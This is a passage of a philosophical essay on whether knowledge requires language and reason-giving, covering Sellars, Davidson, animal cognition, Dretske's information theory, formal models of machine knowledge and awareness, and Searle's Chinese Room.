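Sellars asked what would make a remark such as "This is green" express knowledge. Suppose Jones says it only when he is looking at something green in normal light. We can then infer from his remark that something green is there, which gives the remark some authority. But we can infer the temperature from a thermometer in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* points out that thermometers don't know anything.

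Sellars therefore added that Jones must recognise this authority himself. He must know that when he says "This is green" in normal light, there is usually something green in front of him. If someone challenged him, he could argue that he has just called the thing green, that the light is normal, and that there is therefore good reason to think it is green. He has to be able to reason this way, though he does not do so every time he sees something green. In Sellars's view, to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims or at least are able to, rather than to describe it as a psychologist might.

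Richard Rorty took this to mean that knowledge is a kind of social standing. O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, quotes his comparison between a child who enters the space of reasons at about four and a young person who acquires rights and responsibilities on turning eighteen. Rorty says that in both cases the person's relations with others change, but nothing inside the person does. The comparison is only half right, because turning eighteen need not change anything inside a person, while a child who has learnt to give reasons can do something she could not do before.

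Sellars's requirement seems to make it impossible to start knowing anything. Jones can learn only from past observations that his colour reports are reliable, but those observations were knowledge only if he already knew that his reports were reliable, and so on. Sellars replied that the early observations need not have been knowledge. As a child, Jones said "green" in front of green things without knowing that they were green. Now that he has mastered the language, he remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence that his reports are reliable.

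This stops the regress, but few adults can remember ever calling something green as a small child, so few could cite the evidence that Sellars asks for. William Alston objected more generally that such views confuse being justified with being able to show that one is justified. Simple sums support his objection, since most people know them but could not justify them.

Smithies would ask why an experience cannot justify a belief by itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Sellars answers with a dilemma. A bare sensation is neither true nor false, so it cannot serve as a premise for a belief. A state that can be true or false, such as the thought that something here seems green, can serve as a premise, but having it requires other knowledge. Sellars argued for this by going through the candidates one by one, so he may have missed some.

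He supported the second half of the dilemma with a story about John, a tie seller who installs electric lights in his shop and then keeps calling blue ties green. Customers take the ties into daylight and correct him. He learns to say "It looks green" instead, which expresses his inclination to call the tie green while withholding the claim that it *is* green. Nobody could withhold that claim without first being able to make it, so talk of how things look depends on talk of how they are. That seems right about the judgement that something looks green. But it doesn't show that the look itself depends on the ability to make such claims, and Smithies's view that birds can know things through perception requires only the look.

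If all awareness needs language, so does awareness of one's own mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that this makes it hard to see how people get the concept of a thought. They cannot get it by noticing their own thoughts, since noticing them already requires the concept, and nobody can point out a thought to them as they might point out a cow. To show how people could get the concept, Sellars imagined a community who can talk only about public things. One of them wonders why his neighbours act intelligently even when they are silent, and suggests that something like speech is going on inside them. Once his neighbours have learnt this theory, they can report their own inner speech directly. Sellars agreed with Skinner that people have to learn from others how to describe their own minds but, unlike Skinner, he thought that inner episodes cause outward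 behaviour and that people had thoughts before anyone had a word for them.

### The parrot

Robert Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* divides observation into two abilities. The first is responding reliably to differences in one's surroundings. Even a lump of iron has this ability, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The second is taking part in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". If a parrot were trained to squawk "That's red" exactly when an English speaker would, it would report red things reliably but still lack the second ability.

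Brandom holds that grasping the concept of red consists in being able to make the inferences that connect it to other concepts. A speaker who says "That's red" is committed to its being coloured and not green, and if someone tells her that it is scarlet, she can conclude that it is red. A parrot that squawks "That's red" does not make these inferences, so the squawk means nothing to it, although we can draw conclusions from the squawk as we can from a dial. On this view, no language could consist only of labels for what is in front of the speaker. A child who could say "red" and "green" correctly but do nothing further with the words would not yet have said anything. The same is true of a pupil who can recite a formula but cannot use it.

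Brandom describes the speaker's grasp as a kind of know-how, so she need not be able to state the rules she follows. This protects him from Ryle's regress but makes it less clear why the know-how has to be linguistic. Suppose a pigeon has learnt that one of its two keys is always red, and the experimenter covers one of them. If the bird sees that the uncovered key is green and goes straight to the covered one, it has done something very like concluding that the covered key is red. Brandom could call this one more trained response, but he would then have to say what an animal could do that would be more than a trained response. If he answers that it would have to speak, he has assumed what he set out to show. The parrot example does establish that a reliable response unconnected to anything else is not knowledge.

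### The dog at the wrong tree

In his 1972 lecture "Thoughtless Brutes", Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog does not see this and stands with its paws on the oak, barking up at the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Malcolm thought they would be right. But he distinguished *thinking* that something is so from *having the thought* that it is so. Having the thought means formulating it or having it occur to you, and he held that only a creature with a language can do that. The same distinction applies to people. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road thinks that a child may follow it, even if that thought never crosses her mind. Malcolm accused Descartes of ignoring this distinction and so denying that animals have minds.

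The distinction partly supports each side, because it makes language necessary for explicit thoughts but not for belief. But Malcolm based it mainly on how people talk, and people also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Donald Davidson, who used Malcolm's example of the dog in his 1982 paper "Rational Animals", asked what makes it true that the dog believes anything.

He first asked exactly what the dog believes. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? The dog seems to have no beliefs about the age of trees, or about roots, leaves or anything else that would show it thinks of the oak as a tree. Wittgenstein had made a similar remark, mentioned in the university notes *Donald Davidson*, that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow.

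Such examples show that animals cannot think everything we can, but not that the dog has no beliefs, because our words may not fit the beliefs it has. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, gives the example of a German who says that praying before meals is his neighbours' *Gewohnheit*. The word covers both habits and customs, and no single English word fits every use of it. Nobody concludes that Germans have no beliefs about *Gewohnheiten*. Likewise, the dog may have a belief about the oak that "tree" translates badly, perhaps because the dog sorts things by whether cats climb them.

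### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson agreed that these difficulties were not decisive, and he offered another argument for the same conclusion. He was writing about belief, but we can extend the argument to knowledge by adding a first step:

1. Anyone who knows that something is so believes that it is so.
2. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised to find that one of them was wrong.
3. To be surprised in this way is to believe that one's earlier belief was false, which takes the concept of belief.
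4. Only a creature with a language has the concept of belief.
5. So a creature without a language has no beliefs and knows nothing.

Radford would reject the first step, that knowledge requires belief, because he thought Albert knew the date of the queen's death without believing it. But his example hardly shows that the pigeon knows anything, because Albert, unlike it, had learnt the date in words.

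The next two steps are more doubtful. Davidson's example was a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised, and he realises that he was mistaken. "Surprise" may mean only that something violated his expectation and he now expects something else. A dog that finds its bowl empty can be surprised in that sense, but then the third step is false, because the dog can change its mind about the bowl without thinking about its own beliefs. Or surprise may include the thought "I was wrong". Then the third step is true by definition, but we no longer have a reason to accept the second, because a creature might have beliefs and revise them without ever noticing that it had been mistaken.

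Davidson thought that a creature has a belief only if it understands that the belief could be false. The possibility of error matters, but the creature need not be able to recognise the error. In Malcolm's example, a dog barks up an oak when the cat is in a maple. The dog's behaviour would make sense if the cat were in the oak, and we can say this without deciding whether the dog has any idea of a mistake.

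*Davidson's Master Argument* notes that Davidson sometimes used a different criterion, which required only a concept of objective truth. On a modest reading, having this concept means having some grasp of the difference between how one takes things to be and how they are. This makes the early steps of the argument easier to accept but the fourth step harder, because while a full concept of belief might well need language, it is much less obvious that an animal needs language to treat a thing as different from how it first appeared.

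For the fourth step, Davidson relied on conversation. Two people who talk about the same thing from different places must accept that it may seem different to each of them, and so they get the idea of a world that does not depend on either of them. This may be one way to get the idea, but Davidson admitted that he could not prove it was the only way. He said that he could not think of another.

Speech may not even guarantee a grasp of what belief is. Gauker objects that Davidson recognises only communication in which the hearer assigns meanings to the speaker's words, and he argues that people can cooperate through speech by the simpler means of mental imagery. If he is right, someone could talk and listen without much idea of what belief is. Three-year-olds seem to be an example, since they talk fluently but often fail standard tests of understanding false belief. If steps 2 and 3 were true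 and the tests were a fair measure, these children would have no beliefs either. Conversely, some adults with severe aphasia pass such tests after losing most of their grammar, though they had used language all their lives until then.

### Animals as knowers

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Hilary Kornblith argues that these philosophers are wrong to study our concept of knowledge instead of knowledge itself, just as someone who wants to know what gold is should examine gold and not our concept of it. Biologists who study animal behaviour say that animals know where they have hidden food or where a predator is. Kornblith thinks these biologists are describing a real natural phenomenon, and that human knowledge is the same phenomenon.

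Kornblith identifies knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable capacity. We can explain why a bird found a particular seed just by saying that it had a true belief about where the seed was. But to explain why birds of that kind survive in their environment, we have to mention a capacity that regularly gives them true beliefs, because natural selection works on capacities, not lucky guesses. Giving reasons to one another plays no part in this explanation. People do give reasons, and it is often useful, but Kornblith thinks a creature can know things without doing so.

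A follower of Sellars will say that Kornblith has changed the subject, because she was asking what entitles someone to make a claim and he has explained how birds survive. Kornblith's best reply is that the biologists' category covers most of what we ordinarily call knowledge, including much of our own. But his account assumes that birds have beliefs, and Davidson's argument, if it worked, would show that they don't.

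Sellars later credited animals with much more than he had in 1956. In papers of 1980 and 1981, as O'Shea reports, he said that some animals construct maps of their surroundings and of their own place in them, and that natural selection can produce this ability, as it has in bees. He now found it "perfectly intelligible" that a creature could be aware of something *as* something before it had any language. He also allowed that animals make simple inferences, such as from smoke here to fire nearby. On this later view, they lack symbols for "if", "all" and "some", so they cannot represent the general principle that where there is smoke there is fire. A Sellarsian can still deny that the animal *knows* there is a fire, by insisting that a knower must be able to justify what she believes.

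In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson turns the later view into a test of whether animals have concepts. A map can represent particular things, with their features and positions, without using concepts. So if an animal solves a problem that no map of this kind would be enough to solve, it must have concepts. Matching a large oval to a large triangle is not such a problem, because the animal could mark large things on its map and look for that mark. In Nelson's test, the animal sees a card with two different shapes and must choose between a card with two other shapes that differ from each other and a card with two that are alike. The correct card shares no shape with the first, only the relation of difference. Crows and Amazon parrots chose correctly in 73% of such trials without any training on them.

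Nelson gives two reasons why a map could not represent sameness and difference. The first is that a map that used the distance between two symbols to show that things differ could no longer use distance to show how far apart they are. This is not very convincing, because a map can use other markings. A road atlas can put matching stars beside twinned towns and still show the distance between them. The second, better reason is that we cannot say whether two things are "the same" until we know in what respect. Two playing cards, for example, may have the same suit but different numbers. Sameness therefore relates features of things and is not another feature to mark on the map. Even so, Sellars might have replied that concepts require logical symbols, an objection that Nelson leaves for later work.

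Nelson also argues that an animal could meet Sellars's condition for knowledge. Taken literally, the condition would mean that few people besides philosophers have perceptual knowledge, so sympathetic readers such as O'Shea soften it. On their reading, a knower needs only an implicit grasp of when her perception is reliable, which she shows by distinguishing how things look from how they are. Chimpanzees that had seen the effect of distorting lenses could pick the larger grape even when the lenses made the other one look larger, much as John learned to do with the colors of his ties. A strict Sellarsian will object that the chimpanzees do not have knowledge because they have not justified anything to anybody. But anyone who softens the condition so that ordinary people can meet it needs a reason not to do the same for chimpanzees.

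### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. With help from the police, a witness can put together a likeness from pictures of noses, chins and eyes, but he still cannot say how he recognises the right nose.

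Polanyi's other famous example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve keeps her up. Polanyi pointed out that, for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of her speed. In symbols,

1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle at which she leans, v her speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. If she leans at 5 degrees while riding at 4 metres a second, she needs a curve with a radius of about 19 metres. At half that speed she needs one of less than 5 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

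These examples do little to refute the language-based view. The witness can say what he knows, which is that this is the man. If someone asks for his grounds, he can answer that he is good at recognising faces, which is roughly what Sellars asked of Jones. He cannot list the features he relies on, so the examples do refute the view that a knower must be able to articulate everything her judgement depends on, but neither Sellars nor Brandom held that view. The cyclist is not a counterexample either, because the cyclist has know-how and their claims were about knowing that something is so.

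Polanyi also argued, more ambitiously, that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, because understanding a sentence or applying a rule is a skill that nobody can fully put into words. Brandom could accept this, since he treats the grasp of a concept as practical mastery. But it raises the question of why knowledge should be restricted to speakers. The witness knows who the man is mainly because he can recognise the face, and a dog that recognises its owner may have a very similar ability. The witness can also say who the man is, but it is not clear why that should turn something that was not knowledge into knowledge.

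### Two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa avoids having to choose by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it succeeds through skill. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because the believer is competent in such matters. An apt belief is animal knowledge, which people have as well as animals. For reflective knowledge, the believer must also have an apt belief that her first belief is apt. If we write Kp for animal knowledge that p, reflective knowledge is KKp.

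On this scheme, Jones has reflective knowledge that the tie is green. The superblindsighter has animal knowledge on his first day and reflective knowledge once he has learnt how reliable he is. This seems a better description than Smithies or the reliabilists could give. Much of the dispute over Sellars also disappears, because he set out the conditions for reflective knowledge while his critics were defending animal knowledge.

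Kornblith objects that reflection is just another way of forming beliefs, and people are often bad at it. Someone who reflects on her beliefs and invents flattering reasons for them hasn't reached a higher grade of knowledge. Sosa can answer that reflective knowledge requires the second belief to be apt too, so poor reflection doesn't count. More importantly, the compromise doesn't answer Davidson, because the pigeon has animal knowledge only if it has beliefs, which Davidson denies. Reflective knowledge also doesn't obviously need language, since it requires a belief about a belief rather than the ability to state one.

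### Good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked what people need a concept of knowledge for. He imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone on the ground wants to know whether a tiger is coming, and someone up a tree can see. The person on the ground needs to pick out an informant who is likely to be right, willing to tell him, and recognisable as reliable. Craig suggested that the concept of a knower began as the concept of such an informant.

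Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, such as the rings from which we can work out a tree's age. Brandom's parrot is a mere source. Craig's story thus explains why being able to say what one knows seems so central to knowing it, without claiming that speech creates awareness or belief.

It also explains why we credit people with knowledge they never share. I may want to find informants for my friends as well as myself, or for some later occasion, so it is useful to consider who is right and reliable regardless of whether they will talk to me today. The concept of knowledge gradually loses its connection with any particular inquirer, until even a spy who dies without telling anyone her secret counts as knowing it.

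It is unclear from Craig's account how far the process goes. If we can drop the requirement that a knower be willing to tell us anything, we might also drop the requirement that she be able to. A guard dog that has heard a burglar could then count as a knower. The reason people first needed a concept does not settle what it applies to. They may first have needed a word for fish because they wanted to eat them, but the word also covers poisonous fish.

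## Functionalist and formal accounts of knowledge

A functionalist would decide whether the guard dog knows about the burglar by asking what is going on inside it. If the sound of the burglar has put the dog into a state that makes it bark, keeps it from its food and sends it to the right window, the dog may well know that someone is there. In people, a state like this can also lead to speech, but the dog can know without speaking.

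Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. Behaviourists tried to define mental states without those relations, which is why Russell had trouble with the man and the arsenic. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, recalls a similar objection from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, that a man who wants an ice cream will still refuse one if he thinks the cone is full of axle grease. Functionalists accept that what people do depends on several states at once, so they include the other states in the definition.

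Defining states in terms of one another need not be circular, as a bedside lamp with a single button shows. The lamp has two states, A and B. In A, pressing the button turns the light on and puts the lamp into B. In B, pressing it turns the light off and puts the lamp back into A. Each definition refers to the other state, yet together they distinguish the two without referring to springs or wires. Functionalists hope to define believing, wanting and knowing in the same way, all at once. For instance, a person's knowledge that a shop is shut is normally caused by the shop's being shut, by way of a sign or a dark window. If she wants milk, this knowledge leads her to go to another shop, and if she believes that this shop closes only on Sundays, it leads her to conclude that it is Sunday. In the simplest version of the theory, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, mental states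 are states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose next step depends on its input and its present state.

### Thermometers and information

Functionalists still have to say which causes make a belief knowledge. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), the philosopher David Armstrong used a good thermometer as a model for knowledge that isn't inferred from other beliefs. The thermometer's reading matches the temperature because laws of nature connect the two in an instrument of that kind. Similarly, a woman who looks outside and believes it is raining knows that it is if the laws of nature ensure that someone with her eyes and brain, standing where she is, would believe it only if it were true. She doesn't need to know anything about these laws. Sellars had used the thermometer to argue that a knower must be able to give reasons. On Armstrong's account, a thermometer knows nothing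 because it has no beliefs, not because it can't give reasons.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, made the connection between belief and fact more exact. He started from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much uncertainty a signal removes. When a fair die lands on three, it reduces six equally likely possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. This is an amount, and Dretske also wanted to say *what* information a signal carries. His definition was:

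A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that some petrol is left only if, given its reading, some is certain to be left. The probability has to reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. A thermometer in Dretske's room carries the information that his room is at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, but no information about his neighbour's room, even if that is also at 72 degrees, because it would have read the same if the neighbour's room had been colder.

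Jaeger (2004) reports that Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or causally sustained by information. This definition explains why Henry, who looked at the one real barn in a county full of barn façades, did not know that there was a barn. A façade would have looked the same to him, so what he saw did not make it certain that there was one.

Dretske gave three arguments for his strict requirement that the probability be 1. First, suppose that 0.9 were enough, and that a signal made it 0.91 probable that a shop was open and 0.91 probable that it had milk. If these were independent, the probability of both would be only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, if a letter made it 0.91 probable that a telegram had come, and the telegram made it 0.91 probable that a ship had sailed, the letter might make the sailing only 0.83 probable,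 so the information would be lost even though each link had passed it on. Third, if someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know just from this that the ball is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that anyone has the *information* that it is.

The arguments are good, but no real instrument seems to meet the standard. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, objected that scientists have long recognised errors whose causes nobody can find and remove, and that these errors will persist whatever we do. If so, signals never make anything certain, and nobody knows anything by perception. Dretske answered that only relevant alternatives count. The mere possibility of a sound gauge sticking does not stop a driver from knowing that she has petrol. This is probably right about the driver, but it makes the definition less exact than it looked, since we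 now have to decide which possibilities are relevant before we can say that the probability is 1.

A fuel gauge carries information but knows nothing. Dretske explained this by saying that a belief is an inner structure, presumably in the brain, that acquired the function of carrying certain information when the creature learnt something. A belief is false when the structure fails to perform that function. A pigeon trained to peck at a red key seems to have a belief in this sense. During its training, some state of its brain came to control its pecking because that state occurred when the key was red. If a reflection later triggers the same state, the pigeon will wrongly take a key to be red. The gauge has no beliefs because its needle got its function from an engineer, not through learning. However, if a chick hatched already able to recognise grain, it would be strange to deny that it knew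 grain when it saw it just because it had not learnt to recognise it.

### Knowledge as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute beliefs without first finding anything in the brain. In *True Believers* (1981) he described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The first is to work it out from the physics of its parts, which is hopeless in practice. The second is to work it out from the design of its program. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to assume that the machine wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then ask what move would be best. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this third method predicts reliably and in enough detail really does have beliefs, and that there is no further fact about whether it truly believes.

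He was willing to apply this to a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, though we gain almost nothing by saying so. He also thought it was hard to say what such a belief is about, because the same device could control the water level in a tank, and nothing in it ties it to rooms rather than tanks. If we add ways for it to see the room, fetch fuel and close windows, it will work in fewer other surroundings, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the room.

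Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar proposal in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Engineers can describe a computer as circuits or as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell added a higher level, where we describe only the machine's goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The single principle at this level is that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to the agent to predict its behavior by this principle. So if a hungry pigeon pecks the red key, we may say it knows that pecking red brings grain, without specifying how it stores this knowledge.

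Both proposals avoid Russell's difficulty with arsenic by attributing goals and knowledge together. But several combinations often fit what an agent does. The man who leaves the arsenic alone may know that it is poison or may just dislike the smell. Observing him for longer will rule out some combinations. A more serious worry is whether something has knowledge just because attributing it helps us predict what that thing does. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, noted that we say an automatic door "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell. He thought we talk this way because tools serve our purposes, and that this is no evidence that the door knows anything in the sense in which he understands English.

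### What a thermostat knows

Computer scientists had a practical reason for wanting a definition of machine knowledge, since they wanted to prove that their machines would behave properly. According to Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, most of his colleagues thought that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that states the fact, or can derive such a sentence from others that it stores. He proposed to look instead at how the machine's state is related to the state of its surroundings. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (1986), this becomes a definition:

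A machine in internal state s knows p if and only if p holds in every situation in which the machine could be in s.

In a simplified example, a thermostat's switch closes when the room is below 18 °C and opens otherwise, and only four situations can occur.

| Situation | Room temperature | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 °C | closed |
| 2 | 16 °C | closed |
| 3 | 19 °C | open |
| 4 | 23 °C | open |

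When the switch is closed, the situation must be 1 or 2. The room is below 18 °C in both, so the thermostat knows that the room is below 18 °C. It does not know that the room is at 12 °C, because that is false in situation 2. The thermostat contains no sentence about temperature. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used this idea to build machines from a description of what the machines should know, and the finished machines contained no symbols for those facts.

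Suppose the switch sometimes sticks, so that the room is warm one in every hundred times the switch is closed. We have to add a fifth situation, in which the room is at 19 °C and the switch is closed. "The room is below 18 °C" is false in that situation, so the thermostat no longer knows it, even on the ninety-nine occasions when it is right. If the switch can stick at any temperature, the thermostat knows nothing about how warm the room is. It knows at most that either the room is below 18 °C or the switch has stuck.

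We could relax the definition to require only that p hold in 99 cases out of 100, but then Dretske's problem about conjunctions returns. If a building has a hundred such thermostats, all closed and independent, the probability that all the rooms are cold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A central controller would know of each room that it was cold, yet at least one room would probably be warm. The alternative is to leave sticking switches out of the list of possible situations. A designer can reasonably do this, because she then proves what the machine knows *provided that* its sensors work. Whether a particular thermostat knows that the room is cold then depends partly on what we choose to leave out.

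The definition also implies that a machine knows everything that follows from what it knows. If a machine in state s knows p, then p holds in every situation in which the machine could be in s. If q follows from p, then q holds in all those situations too, so the machine knows q. The machine knows every truth of logic and mathematics as well, since these hold in every situation. By this standard, both the thermostat and the pupil who could recite the quadratic formula but not use it knew that the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 3 and 2.

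On Rosenschein's definition, knowing that one knows is equally easy. A working thermostat knows that the room is below 18 °C whenever its switch is closed, so it also knows that it knows this. Williamson's woman on the cold morning could fail to know that she knew she felt cold, because she could not tell each moment from the next but could tell dawn from noon. The KK principle holds for a machine because if it is in the same internal state in situations A and B, and in B and C, it is in the same state in A and C. So if we read Sosa's KKp in Rosenschein's sense, a thermostat would have reflective knowledge without reflecting on anything. Rosenschein's definition is useful for saying what information a machine has, but it has little to do with understanding in the ordinary sense.

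### Having a proposition in mind

The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, tried to describe knowers who are not perfect logicians. Their idea was that a person needs to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. They called knowledge of the undemanding kind, which extends to every logical consequence, *implicit*. As *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) restates their later model, someone *explicitly* knows a sentence if it is true in every situation she considers possible and she is also aware of the sentence. If Lp means that she implicitly knows p and Ap that she is aware of it, then explicit knowledge is

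Kp = Lp and Ap.

"Aware" here means having something present in mind or taking it into account, as Schipper (2014) explains in *Unawareness*. This differs from factual awareness, because people can be aware of a proposition in this sense even when it is false. Schipper thinks it natural to assume that anyone aware of p is also aware of not-p, since a person who can think about penicillin killing bacteria can also think about it not doing so. No one could be aware of both as *facts*. This kind of awareness also doesn't imply any experience.

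Schipper illustrates the model with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the share price by $20, but not that someone might discover a new use for the firm's product, which would raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the new use but not the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen. The owner explicitly knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit. He also knows implicitly that he himself has not thought of the new use, because this is true in every situation he considers possible. But he cannot know it explicitly, because the sentence mentions the new use, which he does not have in mind.

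Implicit knowledge hardly looks like knowledge. Schipper says it is as if Newton had claimed that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Some people reply that implicit knowledge is what a person would know if she became aware of the matter, but Schipper objects that becoming aware may also change her information.

Adding awareness does not always turn implicit knowledge into real knowledge, either. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, objects that someone can accept a set of axioms, have one of their theorems clearly in mind and still doubt it. Similarly, if a friend suggests to the pupil that the answer might be 3, he has the right answer in mind, and it follows from what he has learnt, but he still can't tell that it is right. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) avoids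 this problem by no longer counting everything that is both implicitly known and in mind as explicit knowledge. Its example is a geometry problem that some students solve and others do not, depending on whether they are aware of the facts they have learnt. This is more realistic, but seeing that a conclusion follows is something a person does, as Ryle's student showed, and a list of what she has in mind does not capture it.

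### Why unawareness is hard to model

Economists want to describe people who overlook possibilities altogether, for example when writing contracts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, discuss a man who is having a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He does not know that they forbid it, and he does not know that he does not know. The usual models of knowledge cannot represent such a person.

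Such a model has a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event E, such as the city's forbidding the driveway, is the set of states in which it happens. K(E) is the set of states in which the man knows that E has happened, U(E) is the set of states in which he is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about unawareness:

- Plausibility: if he is unaware of E, he does not know E, and he does not know that he does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
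- KU introspection: he never knows that he is unaware of E in particular, so K(U(E)) = ∅. (He may know that there is *something* he has overlooked.)
- AU introspection: if he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

The other assumption, necessitation, is that he always knows whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The proof, in the short form that Schipper gives, is:

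1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω.
4. So U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), and by necessitation ¬K(Ω) is empty.

There is therefore no state in which he is unaware of anything. If he were unaware of the regulations, he could not know that he does not know of his unawareness. But it is true in every state that he does not know of it, and by necessitation he knows whatever is true in every state, so he would have to know that he does not know of it.

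A story about Sherlock Holmes shows where the model goes wrong. If a man had broken in last night, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had got in, the cat would have howled. Neither animal made a sound, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson doesn't see what the silence implies and still considers all three possibilities open. He might be called unaware of a human intruder, since he does not know that one came and does not know that he does not know. In this model, he is unaware of it only when nobody came, so "nobody came" and "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" are true in exactly the same state, and the model treats them as one event. Because Watson has the first in mind, the model makes him aware of his own unawareness too.

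Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that anyone who is really unaware of something must violate necessitation, and proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had warned that dropping necessitation is not enough. If we keep the assumption that whoever knows E also knows every event that E implies, then a person who is unaware of even one event knows nothing at all. They traced the difficulty to the states, which are meant to be both the economist's description of how the world might be and the man's own. The states as *he* sees them should not include the regulations. Later models follow this suggestion by giving each person a smaller set of states that leaves out whatever he has not thought of. Fagin and Halpern's model avoids the problem differently, by attaching awareness to sentences, since two sentences can be true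 in the same states while Watson has only one of them in mind.

Rosenschein's definition satisfies necessitation, since whatever holds in every situation holds in every situation in which the machine could be in state s. So if we accept the other three assumptions, there is nothing that a thermostat is unaware of. This does not mean that a thermostat has thought of everything, because the definition does not distinguish between lacking the information that something is so and being unable to conceive of it. We need that distinction to say what a thermostat, a pigeon or a child understands.

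### The Chinese Room

Searle argued that no account of this kind could explain understanding. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a waiter brings a man a burnt hamburger, and the man storms out without paying. The program could use stored information about what usually happens in restaurants to answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this wasn't stated in the story.

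Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself shut in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules identify the Chinese characters only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another a set of questions, and what he hands back the answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he meant this to refute functionalism, which holds that it does not matter what material plays the causal roles.

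Many computer scientists replied that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he did not understand Chinese, it could not either. This doesn't follow, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks, such as a heart's weight of about 300 grams. Searle's better answer was to compare the English and Chinese parts of himself. When he reads a story in English, he knows that it is about hamburgers, but the part of him that handles Chinese knows only which shapes to put after which.

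That difference is real, but it may be a difference in causes and effects. Searle's English word "hamburger" is connected with seeing, ordering and eating hamburgers, while the Chinese characters in the room are connected only with other characters. This suggests the robot reply, one of six replies that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists. If we put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can find a hamburger and pick it up, its symbols will be connected with hamburgers too. Searle responded that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. But on Dretske's account, the relevant question is whether the robot's own states carry information about hamburgers and acquired that function through learning, regardless of what the man knows. A functionalist can therefore agree with Searle that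 the original room understands nothing but deny that this tells us much about the robot.

Searle held that a machine would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. He may be right, but he did not say which powers these are, so we can't use his view to tell whether something unlike a brain has them.

### A conversation from a table

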